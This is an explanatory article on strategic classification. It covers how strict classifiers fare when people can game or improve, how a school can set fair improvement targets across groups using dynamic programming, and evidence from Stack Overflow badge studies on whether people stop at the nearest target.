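This room for error makes learning easier. The employer can take a random sample of people whose ability it knows and set the cutoff at the lowest score among the qualified ones, which is never below θ. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a sample of 60 gives about a 95% chance that the cutoff falls between 60 and 65. In ordinary learning, where people can't move, more examples reduce the error, but no finite number is guaranteed to eliminate it.

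More complicated rules can fail badly, because wrongly accepting a single point can attract many people. In one of the paper's examples, people are qualified if they score between 0.25 and 0.75, except at one unknown point in that range. People outside the range can move to any score, while those inside can't move. A finite sample will almost certainly miss the unknown point. If the learner's rule accepts that point, everyone outside the range, half the population, may move there. A rule cautious enough to make this fairly unlikely rejects many qualified people, so no learner can guarantee an expected error below 25%.

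*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) identifies exactly which families of rules a learner can always learn from. Such a family must meet a standard limit on complexity and, whenever the examples include at least one unqualified person, contain a single most cautious rule that fits them. The paper also extends the theory to examples with some wrong labels and to people who arrive one at a time.

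### Strictness when people can also game

Naggita, Walter and Blum tested strict rules on simulated agents who could both game and improve, and the experiments form a chapter of Naggita's thesis. They used three real datasets, of which Adult records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and the other two record whether Open University students and law students passed. They also used a synthetic dataset with eight features, four for improvement and four for gaming.

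For the real data, the researchers themselves chose which features counted as improvement and which as gaming. Many of their choices are sensible, such as treating education and working hours as improvement and a false age as gaming, but others are odd. The improvement features for the Adult data include a census weight for the number of people a record represents, which nobody can improve. A few features, such as the number of times a student had taken a course before, appear on both lists.

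The researchers also needed a way to tell whether an agent was truly qualified after changing. No dataset records this, so they relied on the predictions of a model that reproduced the original labels perfectly. They used a decision tree, or a collection of trees for the Open University data. Such a model may have memorised the data. When the researchers tested these types of model on records left out of the fitting, accuracy was above 99% for the synthetic data, but about 81% for Adult, 84% for the law students and 67% for the Open University. An agent who changes her features also becomes a record that the model was not fitted to, so the synthetic results are the easiest to trust.

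The decision-maker was a small neural network that estimated each agent's probability *ŷ* of being qualified. The researchers trained it to minimise the average of

−[ *w*FP (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*) + *w*FN *y* log *ŷ* ]

where *y* is 1 for a qualified agent and 0 for an unqualified one. Making *w*FP larger than *w*FN penalises the network more for false positives, so it becomes stricter. Rejected agents then changed their features in whatever direction most helped them pass, within a movement budget *r* of between 0 and 4. In most of the experiments this was a limit on the change in each feature. To judge whether an agent was truly qualified, the researchers kept her improvements and reset her gaming features to their original values.

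They measured success by a utility of (TP − FP)/*n*, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and *n* is the number of agents. It reaches 1 only if everyone ends up both accepted and qualified. Stricter training usually reduced error, and it worked better than raising the network's probability threshold for acceptance. On the Adult data, however, the strictest networks had lower utility than more lenient ones. Naggita attributes this to rejected agents giving up when acceptance was too far away.

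Two networks trained on the synthetic data show that a classifier can reach zero error without reaching full utility. Both had *w*FN = 0.009, and both reached zero error once agents had a budget of 2 or more. The network with *w*FP = 1 reached a utility of only about 90%, while the one with *w*FP = 3 reached 100% at a budget of 4. The first network correctly rejected some unqualified agents who stayed where they were, which adds nothing to error or utility. Under the second, every rejected agent became a true positive. The stricter network did better here, so the Adult result doesn't mean that a bank can always gain by relaxing its rule.

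How strict a classifier should be also depends on how harmful a mistake is. When the researchers weighted each false positive as heavily as eight true positives, the ordinary network did worse on the Adult data than a rule that rejected everyone. It produced only about 2.5 true positives for each false positive, compared with about 80 for one of the strict networks.

In the last comparison, average utility on the Adult and law school data was unexpectedly higher when agents could both game and improve than when they could only improve, especially under strict networks. Naggita suggests that gaming can offset a heavy penalty on false positives. An agent who improves enough to be qualified may still fall short of a strict cutoff, in which case gaming gets her the acceptance she deserves, as it does for Ivan and Hana. But agents who could game also had more features to change, so the experiment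 can't separate the benefit of gaming from the benefit of having more ways to reach the cutoff.

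## Setting target levels that help every group improve

Blum's group has also studied a setting in which nobody can game. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a vocational school that offers projects at several levels of difficulty. A student who completes a project raises her skill to that project's level. All change is genuine, as in the hiring test where a cautious cutoff gave zero error, so the school has no false positives. But a project set at the wrong level can lead students to learn less than they would have without it.

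Each project sets a target level, a skill level that earns credit when a student reaches it from below. A student has a starting skill *p*, which the school learns from an entry test, and an improvement capacity Δ, the most she can raise her skill. She goes to the nearest target τ that satisfies *p* < τ ≤ *p* + Δ. If there isn't one, she gets discouraged and stays where she is. The school wants to maximise social welfare, which here means the total improvement across students.

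Naggita explains that people often treat a goal as a requirement for something else they want, such as a promotion or the freedom to do other things. They might therefore settle for the nearest target because it is the easiest one that counts. The school can at least refuse credit for levels a student has already reached, as when a teacher doesn't let fifth-graders meet a reading goal with second-grade books. This relies on students trying their best on the entry test. A student who did badly on purpose could later earn credit for skill she already had, but the model doesn't cover this kind of gaming either.

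### How an extra target can reduce effort

Suppose Kit starts at 0, Lena starts at 2, and each can improve by up to 3. If the school sets targets at 2 and 5, Kit goes to 2 and Lena goes to 5, for a total improvement of 5. If the school then adds a target at 3, Kit still goes to 2 but Lena stops at 3, and total improvement falls to 3.

Adding a target can lower total improvement, which Ahmadi and colleagues call non-monotonicity. They contrast this with an investment problem in which each investor takes the riskiest portfolio she can tolerate. There, an extra portfolio never does harm because it can only bring an investor closer to her limit.

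The example also shows why the school can't always get every student to improve as much as they can. Kit would need a target at 3 to use his full capacity, but Lena would stop at that target after improving by one unit. The best possible total is therefore 5, although their combined capacity is 6.

### Finding the best targets

The school only needs to consider targets at each student's starting skill, *p*, or upper limit, *p* + Δ, which in the example are 0, 2, 3 and 5. If a target is anywhere else, the school can move it up until it meets one of these positions. The same students still reach it, and each of them improves more.

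Ahmadi and colleagues then use dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones. Once the school has chosen its lowest target, nobody who starts below that target will ever go past it, and nobody who starts at or above it will use it. The school can therefore count the improvement from the lowest target and solve the rest as a separate, smaller problem. If *T*(τ, κ) is the most that students starting at τ or above can improve with κ targets, then

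*T*(τ, κ) = max over τ′ > τ of [ *T*(τ′, κ − 1) + Σ (τ′ − *p*ᵢ) ]

where the sum covers the students who start between τ and τ′ and can reach τ′. With two targets, the options for Kit and Lena are:

| Lowest target | Improvement by students who reach it | Best improvement from the other target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kit 2 | Lena 3, with a target at 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Kit 3, Lena 1 | 0 | 4 |
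| 5 | Lena 3 | 0 | 3 |

The method runs in O(*n*³) time for *n* students, so the work grows at most with the cube of their number. This is much faster than trying every choice of targets, since 100 students can produce 200 possible positions, and there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten of them. The school can also run the method for different numbers of targets to find out how many it needs. In the example, one target gives at most 4, two give 5, and a third adds nothing.

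Maximising total improvement can leave some students with no improvement at all. Suppose ten students start at Lena's level, Kit is still at 0, and the school can offer only one project. A target at 5 produces 30 units of improvement, but Kit doesn't improve. A target at 3 helps all eleven students but produces only 13 units. Ahmadi and colleagues give a version of the program that maximises the total while ensuring that a minimum number of students improve.

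### When groups need different targets

The conflict between Kit and Lena matters more if they belong to different groups, such as students from two neighbourhoods. When a school chose graduation criteria, one set was best for every group. Usually no set of target levels is best for every group, because a target that helps one group can lead another group to stop improving early.

The school can first find the Pareto frontier, which is the set of choices of target levels where giving one group more improvement would mean giving another less. Ahmadi and colleagues find it with a similar dynamic program. For each smaller problem, this program keeps every combination of group totals that no other combination beats, whereas the first program kept only the best overall total. With *g* groups, *k* targets and a largest capacity of Δ, its running time grows as *n*^(*g*+2) × *k* × *g* × Δ^*g*. The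 program is practical only for a few groups because this time increases quickly with *g*.

The school must still choose a point on the frontier. One option is the max-min solution, which makes the smallest group total as large as possible. Another is simultaneous approximate optimality with factor α, which requires that every group get at least a fraction α of what it could have gained if the school had chosen all *k* targets for that group alone.

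The simpler approach of finding the best targets for each group separately and offering them all can leave one group with almost no improvement, as one of the paper's examples shows. With the numbers scaled up, every student can improve by at most 10 units. Group A's students start at 10, 30 and 50, and group B's start at 19, 39 and 59. The best targets are 20, 40 and 60 for group A and 29, 49 and 69 for group B. Either set alone would give its own group 30 units of improvement. When the school offers all six, group A still improves by 30, but each student in group B stops after one unit at a target meant for group A. Group B improves by only 3 units, and that total would approach zero if its students started closer to group A's targets.

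In this case the school can easily fix the problem by lowering group A's targets to 19, 39 and 59. Group B's students already have those levels, so they ignore the new targets. Group A then improves by 27 and group B by 30.

The max-min solution can also leave a group with only a small fraction of its possible gain. In another of the paper's examples, each group has 100 students, every student has a capacity of 1, and the school can set five targets. Group A has one student at each level from 1 to 100, so each target can help only one of them, and the group can gain at most 5. Group B has 20 students at each of five levels, 100.75, 101.75 and so on up to 104.75, and could gain 100 if the targets were set for it alone.

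A max-min solution uses all five targets for group A and puts one of them at 101, where the first 20 students in group B can also use it. Those students gain a quarter of a unit each, so both groups gain 5 units. Moving one of the other four targets to 102.75 would reduce group A's gain by one unit and increase group B's by 20. This is worse under the max-min standard because the smaller total would fall from 5 to 4, even though group A already has its maximum gain and group B has only 5% of its own.

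### A guarantee for every group

The main theorem guarantees that if all students have the same capacity and there are at least as many targets as groups, some set of targets gives every group at least 1/(16*g*³) of its own optimum. The proof constructs such a set in four steps, which the six-target example can illustrate.

1. The algorithm divides the targets equally between the groups and finds the best ones for each group alone. This gives 20, 40 and 60 for group A and 29, 49 and 69 for group B.
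2. It splits each group's targets into four sets by taking every fourth one, and keeps the set that produces the most improvement. This preserves at least a quarter of the group's improvement and leaves a gap of at least 2Δ between its targets. Here each group keeps one target, say 20 and 29.
3. It sets aside the students who no longer improve and moves each target to the best position for those who do. A good share of them must now start near the bottom of the target's range, because otherwise the school would gain by moving the target up.
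4. It puts the groups back together. Where the ranges of several targets start close to one another, it replaces those targets with a single one. It also lowers any target that would fall inside the range of the next one up. Here it lowers 20 to 19, which is the remedy described above.

The resulting targets, 19 and 29, give the groups 9 and 10 units out of a possible 30. That is well above the guarantee for two groups, which is 1/128, or less than 1%. The algorithm is mainly useful for proving that a tolerable compromise always exists. A school with few groups would do better to search the Pareto frontier for the solution with the highest α, which in this example is the set of six targets that gives the groups 27 and 30 units.

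The factor of 16*g*³ comes from three losses. Step 2 can lose a factor of 4, and step 4 can lose a factor of 4*g*². The last factor of *g* is lost because each group had only its share of the targets in step 1, while the theorem compares it with a group that has all of them.

With *g* groups, no method can guarantee every group more than 1/*g* of its possible improvement. Suppose there are two groups of one student each, starting at 0 and 5, and both students have a capacity of 10. If the first target above 0 is at 5 or below, the first student gains at most 5. If it is between 5 and 10, the second student stops there and also gains at most 5. If it is above 10, the first student gains nothing. With *g* groups spaced evenly, some student always gains at most 1/*g* of her capacity.

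For two groups, the best possible guarantee is between 1/128 and 1/2. Naggita's June 2026 thesis still lists this gap as an open problem.

No such guarantee exists when capacities differ. Suppose two students from different groups both start at 0, and one can improve by 1 and the other by 100. If the first student can reach a target, the second will stop there too, after improving by at most 1. So the school must either leave the first student with no improvement or hold the second to 1% of her potential, and that share approaches zero as the difference in capacity grows. This is a serious limitation because groups that have had unequal schooling or free time are likely to have unequal capacities.

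It also seems to affect another result in the paper, a faster way to approximate the max-min solution. The method rounds each group's improvement down to a multiple of a small unit proportional to that group's capacity. Ahmadi and colleagues state the result for groups with different capacities, but their proof relies on the main theorem, which requires all groups to have the same capacity. If the two students' capacities differ enough, the second student's small gain rounds down to zero, and the method may then choose a target that gives the first student nothing. The slower, exact program doesn't have this problem.

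If the school can test only a random sample of students, about Δ²(*k* ln *k* + ln(1/δ))/ε² students are enough to estimate the average improvement under every set of *k* targets. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these estimates are within roughly ε of the values for the whole population.

### Do people stop at the nearest target?

Extra targets do harm only if students stop at the first one they reach. If Kit and Lena kept going until they had used up their capacity, adding the target at 3 would raise their total improvement from 5 to 6. Kit would go from 0 to 2 and then to 3, and Lena would go from 2 to 3 and then to 5. So a school needs to know whether its students stop or keep going before it can tell whether an intermediate target will help.

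The closest large-scale evidence comes from websites that award badges. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues studied several million users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and found that people did more of whatever a badge rewarded as they got close to earning it. In their model, the best place for a badge is often surprisingly hard to reach, and several badges for the same activity work better when they are far apart. This fits the warning about closely spaced targets. But their model has only one type of user, and Ahmadi and colleagues point out that adding a badge for a desired activity always helps in that case.

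Later work suggests that many people hardly respond to badges. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, followed 6,916 Stack Overflow users for five weeks before and after they earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. About 21% voted much more as they approached the badge and then almost stopped. About 42% kept voting at the same rate, and the rest fitted neither pattern. In a separate survey of 70 users, only 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site.

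Hoernle and colleagues also showed that some of the apparent rush towards a badge is a statistical illusion, because people are more likely to cross a threshold on a day when they happen to do a lot. Even if a user's pattern of daily activity never changes, the expected number of actions on the day she earns a distant badge is her daily mean plus the variance divided by the mean. For example, a user who is equally likely to cast no votes or ten votes each day averages five, but she can earn the badge only on a ten-vote day. A graph centred on that day will therefore show a jump that the badge didn't cause.

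The users who almost stopped behave much as Ahmadi and colleagues assume. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020) cite a study that found similar behavior in education, where students tended to leave an online learning system just after answering enough questions for a badge.

Yanovsky and colleagues found more mixed results among Stack Overflow users who had earned a silver badge for making 80 edits to other people's posts. The least active editors returned to their old rate after the badge, but the most active group, 657 people, sped up shortly before it and kept up the new pace for weeks. Some of them may have been working towards the gold badge at 500 edits, with the silver one as an intermediate target. However, the study sorted people by how much they typically edited, apparently over their whole time on the site, so those who stayed busy after the badge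 were more likely to end up in the most active group. Hoernle and colleagues' model has the opposite bias, because it assumes that a badge can never make anyone more active after they have earned it.

Neither study tested the effect of adding a badge between two existing ones, the change that caused the harm in Kit and Lena's school. Such badges also count actions, and someone can cast 600 votes without becoming more skilled. A school could test the assumption more directly by offering an intermediate project to some classes and not others, then comparing how much the students had learned by the end of the year.
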